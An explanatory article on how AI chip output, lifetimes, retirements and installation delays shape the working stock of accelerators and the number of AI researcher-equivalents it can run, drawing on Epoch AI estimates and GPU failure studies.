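# How chip lifetimes and replacement affect the number of AI researchers that chip production can support

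## Counting AI researchers by the chips that run them

AI research labor is the research that AI systems do, such as writing code, designing experiments and checking proofs. A trained AI system can run in as many copies as there are chips to run it, so the amount of AI research labor at any time depends on how many suitable chips are working and how much work each can do. Manufacturers add chips every year, while older ones go out of use because they wear out or can't compete with newer ones. Estimates of a chip's useful life range from about three to six years. This difference could affect the growth of AI research labor a lot or hardly at all, depending mainly on how fast new chips are added.

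### Accelerators, annual output and working stock

An accelerator is a chip built for AI calculations, chiefly multiplying large blocks of numbers. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known kinds. Engineers use accelerators to train models, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers until it performs well, and to run finished models, which is called inference. An AI system working on a research problem uses accelerators for inference, and its experiments may also use them for training.

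A new accelerator can do several times the work of an old one, so the research group Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI's database of deliveries by the main chip designers, converts each chip by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Eight-bit numbers are a low-precision format that the big AI companies now use widely for both training and inference. Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million.

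The unit is based on chip specifications and can be quite inaccurate for inference, because running a language model often depends less on how fast a chip multiplies than on how fast it can fetch numbers from memory. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) therefore compares accelerators by their memory and the links between chips as well as by their operations per second. The choice of measure makes a large difference. According to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the capacity to run AI agents (models that work through long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold.

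Annual chip output is a flow, meaning the capacity of all accelerators delivered in a year. The working stock is the capacity of all accelerators installed and still in use at a given date. The two differ in the same way that a firm's hires in a year differ from its headcount. According to figures on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, the chip company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, or 2 million H100-equivalents, in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Those large shipments are part of the flow, but research runs on the whole stock, which also includes chips delivered in 2024 that are still in use.

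Chip sales and the total stock of chips can grow at different rates. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, reports that total available capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The different periods explain part of the gap. Neither figure exactly measures growth in the working stock, because delivered chips can wait to be installed and Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, reasoning that deliveries grow so fast that old chips are a small part of the total.

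### Three meanings of depreciation

People use "depreciation" for three different things that happen to an ageing accelerator, and they often switch between these meanings when arguing about chip lifetimes.

Physical wear cracks connections and causes memory faults, and eventually the chip gives wrong answers or none. Loss of market value is a fall in the price a buyer would pay. A three-year-old accelerator sells for less than a new one largely because better ones have come on sale, and this obsolescence can lower the price of a chip that works as well as it did on its first day. The accounting charge is the part of an accelerator's purchase cost that a company deducts from each year's profit. The company spreads the cost over several years, called the accounting useful life, and companies have chosen different useful lives for similar hardware.

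Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company pays $30,000 for an accelerator and writes it down in equal parts over five years. After three years, its book value is $12,000, and a second-hand dealer offers $8,000 for it. The accelerator still performs as many operations per second as when it was new, so it can run at least as much research, and probably more, because models now need less computation to do the same work.

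Research capacity falls only when accelerators are retired or their performance drops. Retirement is the permanent removal of an accelerator from use, because it failed or because its owner switched it off. Performance drops when, for example, a worn chip has to run more slowly or stands idle for repairs. A fall in market value does not by itself reduce capacity. An owner has a reason to switch off a working accelerator only when running it earns less than the cost of the power, space and upkeep that switching it off would save, and at that point its economic life is over. The accounting charge is even less closely tied to capacity, since a company can run a chip for years after its book value has reached zero. So if prices of used accelerators fall by, say, 30% a year, it is a mistake to subtract 30% a year from the world's computing capacity.

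### From accelerators to researcher-equivalents

A researcher-equivalent is the amount of AI work that would replace one human researcher working full time, on tasks the AI can do. Language models read and write text in tokens, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word, and tokens give a common measure for the two kinds of worker:

researcher-equivalents = working stock × share used for research × output in tokens per unit of capacity ÷ tokens per researcher-day

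The working stock is measured in H100-equivalents. The share used for research is the fraction of that stock that runs AI systems doing research, as opposed to answering customers, training the next model or running experiments. Companies can change this share much faster than the stock, by reassigning machines. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* tracks how the leading developers divide their computing power among research, training and inference. Even a small share can matter. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of fast AI progress, a leading company at the end of 2027 uses 6% of its computing resources to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each at 50 times human thinking speed. The worldwide share starts lower because much of the hardware belongs to other users. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to a summary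 on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page.

Output in tokens per unit of capacity is the number of tokens that one H100-equivalent produces in a day. It depends on how many calculations the model needs for each token and how close the chip comes to its peak speed. Better software and more efficient models raise output without more chips. Tokens per researcher-day is the number of tokens an AI must produce to match one day of a human researcher's work. It is by far the least certain of the four factors.

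### OpenAI's digital workers in late 2025

The fullest public attempt to put numbers into such a formula is *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an Epoch AI article published by Denain, Ho and Sevilla in October 2025. They started from press reports that suggested OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 800,000 to 1.4 million. They put the share running models, rather than training them or testing ideas, at about 44%, or 480,000.

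Denain and colleagues estimated the number of tokens in two ways, the first of which starts from the hardware. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so 480,000 of them at full speed would perform about 8 × 10²⁵ a day. Inference runs at only about 5% to 30% of peak speed, which reduces the daily total to around 10²⁵. Denain and colleagues guessed that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, uses 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token, with two operations per parameter. That makes 100 to 600 billion operations per token and 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

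The second method starts from usage. ChatGPT users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and the growth rate implied about 4 billion by September. At an assumed 4,000 tokens per message, plus a quarter more for software developers who use the model directly, that gives 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion. Their agreement is limited evidence for this figure, because the first range spans a factor of ten and the second depends on a guess about message length. Google reported 980 trillion tokens for July 2025, or more than 30 trillion a day, which suggests that the order of magnitude is right.

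There are also two ways to estimate how many tokens equal a human workday. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. If a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought, 19 trillion tokens a day amount to about 80 million workers. The second method uses finished work. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, gives models software tasks and records how long the same tasks take people. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to a million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day.

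| Value of a workday | Tokens per worker-day | Workers at 19 trillion tokens a day | Workers per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 | 80 million | about 165 |
| METR tasks, low token use | 800,000 | 24 million | about 50 |
| METR tasks, high token use | 8 million | 2.4 million | about 5 |
| Combined median | about 2.7 million (implied) | 7 million | about 15 |

The last column is a division, which for the median is 7 million ÷ 480,000 ≈ 15. The formula gives the same number, since each H100-equivalent produced about 40 million tokens a day and a worker-day took about 2.7 million. The METR method seems the better guide for research because it compares finished tasks, but those tasks are all in software, and the number of tokens a model needs varies a lot with the job. For example, GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking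 time would suggest.

The 90% interval around the median of 7 million workers runs from 400,000 to about 300 million, or from less than one worker per H100-equivalent to more than 600. An older method, which divides computing power by an estimate of what the human brain does (10¹⁵ operations a second), gives only about 100,000 workers for the same hardware. That is about 70 times below the median, though the article gives the gap as 500 times. Plausible disagreements about chip lifetimes change the count by far less. But if the number of workers per H100-equivalent stays constant, whether at 5 or 50, an error in it multiplies every year's count by the same factor and doesn't affect the growth rate. The effect of chip lifetimes is therefore much easier to see in the growth of AI research labor than in its level.

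The 7 million figure covers only tasks that AI can do. Epoch AI said that OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees, because people do many things that the models of the time could not do with any number of tokens. This limit still mattered in November 2026, when Epoch tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. Epoch reported that none met the standard it sets for employees.

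The 7 million workers were not researchers either, since most of that hardware was serving customers. If OpenAI used 6% of its 1.1 million H100-equivalents for research, the share in the AI 2027 forecast, that would be 66,000 H100-equivalents. At 15 workers each, they would support about a million researcher-equivalents. When Denain and colleagues wrote, the frontier AI companies together had on the order of 10,000 employees, not all of them researchers.

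A newer estimate covers far more hardware. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that currently limits accelerator production, to estimate how many Nvidia GB300 accelerators, or their equivalents, the industry could build from 2025 through 2027. They multiplied that number by how many agents each accelerator could run at once and got 33 to 171 million agents using the most capable models. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times a full-time employee's 40, so these agents would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees.

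That range does not replace the figure of 15 workers per H100-equivalent. Li and Bye count hours of work, treating an agent's hour as equal to a person's, although agents often work much faster and the quality of their output varies. They also count every chip that manufacturers could build in three years, without subtracting retired chips or adding those made before 2025. Still, their comparison of models shows that the choice of model can change the size of the workforce more than years of chip deliveries can. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper and more efficient model, they estimate that the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, at least eleven times as many.

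### Twenty-five times a year

In semi-endogenous growth models, ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, an effect economists call "fishing out". A research workforce of constant size therefore makes slower and slower progress, however large it is. Raising research input to a higher level speeds up progress only temporarily, and a steady rate of progress requires input that keeps growing.

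*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses a model of this kind to estimate that fitting a century of technological progress into ten years would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold, close to doubling every year. The model also includes a second effect that slows progress, which is that researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work ("stepping on toes"). This effect could be severe for a workforce of millions of copies. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report, summarized by Epoch AI, that the ability to divide, coordinate and recombine the work of so many virtual researchers may limit their progress.

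Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who could make the same contribution, and they estimate its growth by multiplying two trends. The computing power available for inference was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the efficiency of inference, meaning how much work of a given quality a unit of computing power can do, was improving about tenfold a year. Multiplied together, these give growth in AI research effort of about 25-fold a year.

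Two trends support their tenfold figure. The first is the falling price of running models. A million tokens cost $20 when GPT-3.5 came out in late 2022, but by March 2025 a faster and better model cost about $0.04, a 500-fold fall in under three years. The second is the growth in training. Each year, developers were using about 4.5 times more computing power in their largest training runs, and better algorithms were making each unit go about three times further, so effective training compute was rising more than tenfold a year. As a rough rule, doubling effective training compute halves the cost of running a model of a given ability. MacAskill and Moorhouse regard 25 as a low figure, because it assumes all the gains go into running more copies, when developers could also choose smarter ones, and because it leaves out improvements made after the main training run, which might raise the figure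 to 75.

In the conversion formula, the 2.5 is growth in the working stock multiplied by the share of it that goes to inference, and the 10 combines growth in tokens per unit of capacity with any fall in the tokens needed for a day's research. Later data put both numbers higher. The first is now 2.6 by 8-bit operations or 4.6 by Li's measure of capacity for agents. For the second, Luke Emberson and David Roodman found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's summary. Multiplying 4.6 by 13 to get 60 would count some hardware improvement twice, because prices fall partly as a result of newer accelerators doing more per dollar. The original tenfold figure has the same problem to a lesser degree, as far as it rests on prices.

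Chip turnover changes the first factor, the capacity of the working stock. When an owner retires an accelerator, that capacity shrinks, but a day's research still takes the same number of tokens. A more efficient model can generally run on an H100 from 2023 as well as on a new chip, though older chips cannot use some software gains.

Suppose, for illustration, that retirements reduce the growth of inference compute from 2.5-fold to 2.2-fold a year. AI research effort then grows 22-fold instead of 25-fold. Because growth compounds, doublings are a fairer way to compare the contributions of hardware and efficiency. The 2.5-fold increase in compute is about 1.3 doublings and the tenfold increase in efficiency is about 3.3, so hardware supplies only 28% of the total. Measured this way, the retirements in this example remove about 4% of yearly growth. Even if retirements cancelled out a whole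 year's chip output, research effort would still grow tenfold a year as long as efficiency kept improving at that pace.

The efficiency trend may not last without more chips, because most of the yearly rise in effective training compute came from bigger training runs, which need more accelerators. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, training runs stop growing, so efficiency improves only through algorithms, by 2.5-fold a year, while inference compute doubles. AI research effort then grows fivefold a year, and hardware accounts for 43% of the doublings. Retirements still cut the yearly growth factor by 12%, but this now removes about 8% of the doublings, twice the share as before.

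## From annual chip output to a working stock

Nobody can count the world's working accelerators directly. Analysts add up deliveries and subtract retirements instead, much as statistical offices estimate a country's stock of machinery from yearly investment. Economists call this the perpetual inventory method, and it comes down to one line:

K(t) = K(t−1) + Q(t) − R(t)

K(t) is the working stock at the end of year t, Q(t) is that year's output, and R(t) is the capacity owners retired during the year. Estimates of output exist, but owners rarely report retirements, so an analyst has to assume a rule for them. There are two standard rules.

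Under a fixed life, every accelerator works for exactly L years. The chips that retire in year t are the ones delivered in year t − L, and the stock is the sum of the last L years of output:

K(t) = Q(t) + Q(t−1) + … + Q(t−L+1)

This suits a company that replaces its machines on a schedule. Random failures fit better with a constant loss rate, under which the same fraction d of the stock disappears every year, whatever the age of the chips:

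K(t) = (1 − d) × K(t−1) + Q(t) = Q(t) + (1 − d) × Q(t−1) + (1 − d)² × Q(t−2) + …

If the same fraction d of the stock is lost each year, chips last 1/d years on average, counting the year of delivery as a full year. Losing a third of the stock each year gives an average life of three years, and losing a sixth gives six. Some chips leave the stock within a year or two, and a few last much longer than the average.

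### Why the lifetime drops out of the growth rate

Suppose output grows by a constant factor G every year. Last year's output was then Q(t)/G, the output of the year before was Q(t)/G², and so on. Putting these into the fixed-life formula gives

K(t) = Q(t) × (1 + 1/G + 1/G² + … + 1/Gᴸ⁻¹) = Q(t) × (1 − G⁻ᴸ) / (1 − 1/G)

The multiplier on Q(t) depends only on G and L, which don't change from year to year. The stock is therefore a fixed multiple of the latest output, so when output grows by a factor of G, the stock does too.

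The proof also works when some chips last longer than others. Write S(a) for the share of chips still working a years after delivery. The stock is Q(t) × (S(0) + S(1)/G + S(2)/G² + …), which is again output times a constant, provided the pattern of lifetimes stays the same over time. For a constant annual loss rate d, the multiple is G/(G − 1 + d). If every chip lasts L years, the stock reaches its steady path once output has grown by a factor of G each year for L years. With a constant loss rate, the stock only approaches its steady path, but it does so quickly. At G = 2.5 and d = 1/3, the gap between the ratio of stock to output and its steady value shrinks by nearly three quarters each year.

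The lifetime does affect the level of the stock. Dividing the three-year formula by the six-year formula gives

three-year stock ÷ six-year stock = (1 − G⁻³) / (1 − G⁻⁶) = G³ / (1 + G³)

Here is an illustrative series in which output starts at 1 and grows 2.5-fold a year, close to the recent pace of chip sales:

| Year | Output | Retired, three-year life | Stock, three-year life | Stock, six-year life |
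|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 0 | 9.75 | 9.75 |
| 4 | 15.6 | 1 | 24.4 | 25.4 |
| 5 | 39.1 | 2.5 | 60.9 | 64.4 |
| 6 | 97.7 | 6.25 | 152 | 162 |

By year 6, the stock is only 6% smaller if chips last three years than if they last six. The shorter lifetime removes everything made in the first three years, but that was only 9.75 of the 162 units produced. At this rate of growth, the smaller stock reaches the larger one's present size in about 25 days.

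The gap depends heavily on G. With the same two lifetimes and other assumed growth rates, it looks like this:

| Yearly growth of output | Three-year stock ÷ latest output | Six-year stock ÷ latest output | Gap | Growth needed to make it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.56 | 1.66 | 6% | about 25 days |
| 1.3-fold | 2.36 | 3.44 | 31% | about 17 months |
| none | 3 | 6 | 50% | no growth to make it up |

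If chips are instead lost at a constant rate, with the same average lifetimes, the gaps are 9%, 26% and 50%. At 2.5-fold growth, the gap is wider than with fixed lifetimes because random losses also affect new chips, which make up most of a fast-growing stock.

A change in chip lifetimes affects the stock's growth temporarily. If every owner cut chip lifetimes from six years to three in a single year, with output still growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock would grow 2.35-fold that year and 2.5-fold in every year after. The stock's growth would stay below 2.5-fold, as in the earlier example where retirements cut it to 2.2-fold a year, only if lifetimes kept shortening or output growth slowed.

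### How much of a year's output only replaces old chips

The replacement share is retirements divided by output. With a fixed life of L years, retirements equal output L years ago, Q(t)/Gᴸ, so the share is G⁻ᴸ. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the share is 6.4% for a three-year life and 0.4% for a six-year life. At 1.3-fold growth, the shares are 46% and 21%. If output doesn't grow, the share eventually reaches 100% and the stock stops growing.

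With a constant annual loss rate d and an annual growth factor G, the replacement share is d/(G − 1 + d). At 2.5-fold growth, this is 18% for a three-year average life and 10% for a six-year one. These shares are much higher than the fixed-life ones, again because random losses also remove chips from the newest and largest batches.

All these shares are in H100-equivalents. The shares are larger when counted in chips, because part of the growth in capacity comes from better chips rather than more chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts growth in performance per chip at roughly 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If capacity grows about 2.5-fold a year, the number of chips grows about 1.6-fold. At that illustrative rate, the replacement share is 1.6⁻³, or 24%, for chips with a three-year life and 6% for chips with a six-year life.

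The two counts describe the same events. A new chip does about four times the work of one made three years earlier (1.6³ ≈ 4.1), so an owner who retires 100 old chips needs about 24 new ones to restore the lost capacity. If the owner installs 100 new chips, about 24 replace the lost capacity and the rest add new capacity. The count by capacity is the relevant one for AI research labor.

AI 2027 assumed in April 2025 that chip production, measured by area, would grow 1.65-fold a year and performance per unit of area 1.35-fold. Actual growth in chip numbers has been uneven. According to Epoch AI's quarterly sales table, Nvidia and Google together delivered about 2.3 million chips in 2023 and 6.0 million in 2024, a 2.6-fold rise. In the first three quarters of 2025, they delivered only 27% more chips than in the same months of 2024, while the capacity of those chips tripled. If chip numbers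 kept growing at 27% a year and chips lasted three years, 49% of each year's new chips would replace retired ones.

By contrast, most of the more recent growth in Google's delivered capacity came from more chips. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that the number of TPUs shipped rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total capacity doubled. A replacement share counted in chips for any one year is therefore a poor guide to the next year's share.

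### The wait between delivery and operation

Epoch AI's totals include accelerators that have been delivered but not yet installed, which can't yet run AI researchers. If installation takes m years and output grows by a constant factor of G per year, the working stock today equals the delivered stock of m years ago, which is smaller than today's delivered stock by a factor of Gᵐ. At 2.5-fold annual growth, a three-month wait lowers the working stock by 20% and a six-month wait lowers it by 37%.

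Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives figures close to these. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Of these, about 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it was down to weeks. However, chip companies can book a sale before the cloud company has the hardware, for instance when the buyer is a server manufacturer, so the delay between sale and operation may be longer than CoreWeave's figure suggests.

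A quarter's delay thus lowers the stock about three times as much as a fixed chip life of three years instead of six. Like the lifetime, a constant delay doesn't affect the growth rate, but changing the delay has a one-time effect on the size of the stock. At 2.5-fold growth, cutting the delay from three months to one would raise the working stock by about 16%.

### Growth in sales and in the total since 2022

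Chip sales grew much faster before 2024, when growth settled at 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity sold per quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100. Its quarterly table shows that Nvidia and Google sold about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 and about 534,000 a year later. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a pause between chip generations, since Nvidia had not booked sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

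Emberson's figure of 3.3-fold yearly growth in total capacity since 2022 comes from a trend that Epoch AI fitted to quarterly sales rather than to the running total. If growth were steady, sales and the total would grow at the same rate, and using one for the other would make no difference. But sales growth has dropped from sixfold to 2.5-fold, so the two grow at different rates, and the 3.3-fold average describes neither the early years nor the recent ones.

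In 2025 they did differ. According to Epoch AI, the total tripled that year, while the capacity added was 2.7 times what 2024 had added. It may seem odd that a total can grow faster than the additions to it, but this happens whenever additions used to grow faster than they do now. Leaving retirements aside, the yearly growth factor of the stock is

K(t) / K(t−1) = 1 + Q(t) / K(t−1)

The stock tripled in 2025, which means it gained twice its starting size. If additions had always grown 2.7-fold a year, the stock would have gained only 1.7 times its starting size, because it would have started 2025 larger relative to that year's output. The actual starting stock was unusually small because the boom of 2023 and 2024 began from such a small base.

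The effect fades as the stock catches up. For example, if the stock was 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 13 million of them added that year, and additions grow 2.5-fold a year from there, the stock grows 2.64-fold in 2026, 2.55-fold in 2027 and 2.52-fold in 2028. Its growth would slow for three years in a row even though output kept growing at the same rate.

### Are retirements small enough to leave out?

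Epoch AI's *Methodology* says the typical lifespan of Nvidia's chips is probably three to six years. Epoch AI subtracts no retirements from its totals. It argues that, at recent growth rates, the last two years of shipments would be a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever. Its sales table allows a direct test of this claim. The figures below for 2022 to 2024 are sums of the quarterly estimates from January 2026, and the figure for 2025 is the rest of the 20 million.

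| Year of sale | Capacity sold, million H100-equivalents | Share of all sales by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 | 1.4% |
| 2023 | 1.29 | 6% |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 27% |
| 2025 | about 13 | about 66% |

The argument about the last two years holds because 2024 and 2025 account for 92% of the total. If every chip lasted exactly three years, those sold in 2022 would be gone by the end of 2025, and the total would be 1.4% lower. Even a two-year life would reduce it by only 8%.

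If chips instead failed or went out of use at a constant rate of a third of the stock each year, only about 17.3 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents would remain, 13% less than the published total. At a sixth each year, the total would be 7% lower. Epoch AI calls the effects of depreciation "negligible", which is right for the growth rate and for chips with a fixed life of three years or more. But the word understates the effect on the size of the stock if many chips fail or go out of use early.

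The table leaves out all chips sold before 2022, when Nvidia's installed stock was equivalent to roughly 330,000 H100s, according to an earlier Epoch AI estimate. If chips last six years, the 20 million total is too low by about that amount. If they last three years, it is too high by the 280,000 sold in 2022. Either error is less than 2% of the total.

The table also has no data on Amazon, AMD and Huawei before 2024. Epoch AI puts their combined share at less than 10% of production in early 2024, though its table gives them about 25% of the capacity sold in the first quarter. If they had also supplied a quarter of capacity in 2022, the deduction for a three-year life would still be below 2%.

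These errors are small compared with the uncertainty about sales. In most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in March 2026, after Amazon disclosed volumes, Epoch AI lowered its estimate of Amazon Trainium2 chips sold from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. At about 0.67 H100-equivalents per chip, that correction removed about 740,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the capacity of all the chips in the table for 2022.

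The deduction will grow, however, because the first chips in the data are only now reaching the ages at which owners might retire them, and each later batch is much larger. If additions grow 2.5-fold a year, as in the earlier illustration, a three-year life would remove 3% of the total by the end of 2026 and 5% by the end of 2027. The deduction would then level off at 6.4%, because under steady growth the retired share of all capacity ever sold equals the replacement share. Until then, the rising deduction would slightly reduce the stock's growth, from 2.64-fold to 2.60-fold in 2026 and from 2.55-fold to 2.50-fold in 2027.

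AI 2027 forecasts both chip output and the resulting stock for each year, so running the perpetual inventory equation backwards gives the implied retirements. In 2025, for example, a starting stock of 8.5 million H100-equivalents plus 11 million of output should give 19.5 million, but the forecast has 18 million, which implies 1.5 million retired. The same subtraction gives 3 million for 2026 and zero for 2027. No sensible retirement rule produces that sequence, and the differences are probably rounding. The forecast reaches 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, so rounding can hide retirements of a few million.

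Epoch AI did subtract failed chips in its earlier Nvidia estimate, which covers growth from 2019 to the end of 2024. Epoch started from a list of known AI data centers, scaled it up to match Nvidia's reported revenue, and removed chips as they failed, assuming lifetimes that varied around an average of five years. The stock grew 2.3-fold a year. Growth was the same with average lifetimes of three and nine years, but the total rose from 3 × 10²¹ operations a second with the shorter lifetime to 4 × 10²¹ with the longer. When Epoch varied the delay between sale and operation from one month to six, growth stayed between 2.3-fold and 2.4-fold a year.

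This is the steady-growth result in a calculation based on real sales. The gap in the totals is 25%, whereas the fixed-life formula predicts 8% for a uniform three-year life at this growth rate. Rounding to a single digit may account for much of the difference, and variation in chip lifetimes accounts for some of it. When some chips last one year and others five, the early failures remove more capacity than the late survivors preserve, because the early failures come from more recent, larger batches. With the spread of lifetimes that Epoch AI assumed, a three-year average life removes roughly 15% of everything ever sold.

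The same data show how old chips can become unimportant without being retired. Nvidia's Volta generation, released in 2017, made up 96% of the company's installed AI capacity in early 2020 but only 2% at the end of 2024, when an estimated three quarters or so of Volta's peak capacity was still in use. Its share fell because Nvidia sold so many newer, faster chips.

Ignoring retirements causes little error when chip output grows fast, but much more when it grows slowly. If shipments have grown steadily by 2.5-fold a year, the last two years make up 84% of everything ever sold. At 1.3-fold a year they make up 41%, and a total that never subtracts old chips would be nearly twice the capacity still in use if chips last three years.

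## Physical failure and observed years in service

The deduction for retirements depends partly on how often accelerators fail permanently. Few owners publish that rate. They more often publish how many times hardware problems interrupted a training job, and readers can easily mistake those interruptions for permanent chip failures.

### What breaks in an AI server

A typical AI server holds eight GPUs, along with ordinary processors, storage drives, network cards and cooling equipment. Each GPU has its own fast memory, power circuits and links to other GPUs. A fault in any of these parts can stop a job.

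Bits stored in a GPU's memory sometimes flip from 0 to 1 or back. The GPU corrects a single flipped bit automatically. When two bits flip in the same piece of data, the GPU can detect the error but not correct it, and the program using that data usually has to stop. Recent Nvidia GPUs can then swap the faulty row of memory for a spare one. Operators replace a GPU when it runs out of spare rows and the errors keep returning.

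Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, has 1,168 Nvidia A40, A100 and H100 GPUs. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 855 days of its error logs, mainly from the A40s and A100s because the H100s had just arrived. Errors in the rest of the GPU hardware were more than 30 times as common as memory errors. The least reliable part was the GPU system processor, a small processor that does some of the driver software's work. Nearly all of its errors disabled the GPU until someone rebooted the server, which in one case took 23 hours. Losing contact with the power management unit could leave a GPU unable to change its clock speed, and usually led to further errors that crashed the job. Errors on NVLink, the connection between GPUs in a server, did less harm, and about a third of the affected jobs still finished because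 the link resends damaged data.

Memory was a bigger problem at Meta. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) classifies 678 interruptions of a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. GPU memory caused 23% of them, and faulty computation in the GPU caused 7%. Devices on the server's internal connections, including drives and GPUs, caused 18%, and network switches and cables caused 5%. Cooling equipment caused only two interruptions, although heat can also shorten a GPU's life without being recorded as a cause.

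### Interruptions, repairs and permanent losses

An interruption stops a job, while a repairable fault keeps hardware out of use until someone resets it, reboots the server or replaces a part. Only a permanent loss counts as a retirement.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports the most widely cited failure figures. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected. About 78% of the unexpected interruptions had confirmed or suspected hardware causes, and 58.7% were GPU problems. That is about 246 GPU problems, or 10 per 100 GPUs per year. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times because software handled the rest. These figures count interruptions to training, and a GPU that causes one may be working again within minutes.

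The share of failures that a restart fixes varies widely. According to *Leto* (2026), a paper on crash recovery, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, but 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. A reset or a new cable may fix failures that a restart doesn't.

Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs show the same pattern. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days among 504 B200 GPUs, equivalent to 22 per 100 GPUs per year. Ten of those failures produced Nvidia error codes, and the prescribed response to all ten was to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) covers 783 B200s and 135 other Blackwell GPUs that ran AI models for customers over 18 weeks. Most failures in that fleet left the GPU usable without a reset.

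Interruption counts can also include the same bad machine many times. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by wrong numerical results to seven servers. Their job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each interruption had destroyed a server, 57% of the fleet would have been gone within a year.

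Some fleets need a lot of repair. IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many cases going back to the vendor, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). If 5% of accelerators failed each month and each repair took two weeks, about 2.5% of the fleet would be idle at any time, even though every accelerator eventually returned to service. At Delta, by contrast, the average GPU server was unavailable only 0.5% of the time.

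Interruptions waste far more computing time in very large training jobs, where one failure can stop every GPU. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and take 10 minutes to recover, leaving only 44% of the time for training. Their method, which lets unaffected groups of GPUs keep training, raises this to 80%. AI systems doing research mainly run inference, where each copy of a model typically uses eight GPUs or fewer, so one failure stops far less work.

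### From a yearly loss rate to a survival curve

With a constant yearly loss rate d, the share of accelerators still working after t years, called the survival curve, is

S(t) = (1 − d)ᵗ

Suppose an owner installs 1,000 GPUs and 2% of the survivors fail each year. After one year 980 are left, after three years 941, and after six years 886. At that rate the average GPU would last 50 years before failing, so almost every GPU would leave service for some other reason.

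Real failure rates change with age. Engineers often describe them with a "bathtub curve", in which failures are common at first, then rare, and common again as parts wear out. New clusters fit the first part of the curve. In *SIGMA* (2025), the availability of a cluster of early-life accelerators rose from 86.3% in the first month to 98.3% in the last. In another cluster, described in the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), the builders cut the daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1%, though repaired machines were more likely to fail again. Part of the improvement in both clusters came from engineers finding and fixing problems, so time alone might not have produced it. Measuring wear-out requires a fleet that has run for many years, and the best evidence comes from two older supercomputers with the same model of GPU.

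### The same GPU in two supercomputers

Titan, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that the machine at first had one failure every seven days, though its operators had expected one a day. Failures began to rise in July 2015, and at the peak Titan was losing 12 GPU nodes a day, equivalent to about 23% a year. Investigators found a manufacturing fault on the card that carried the GPU. The GPU chip was sound, but staff couldn't easily repair the card, so they had to replace the whole unit.

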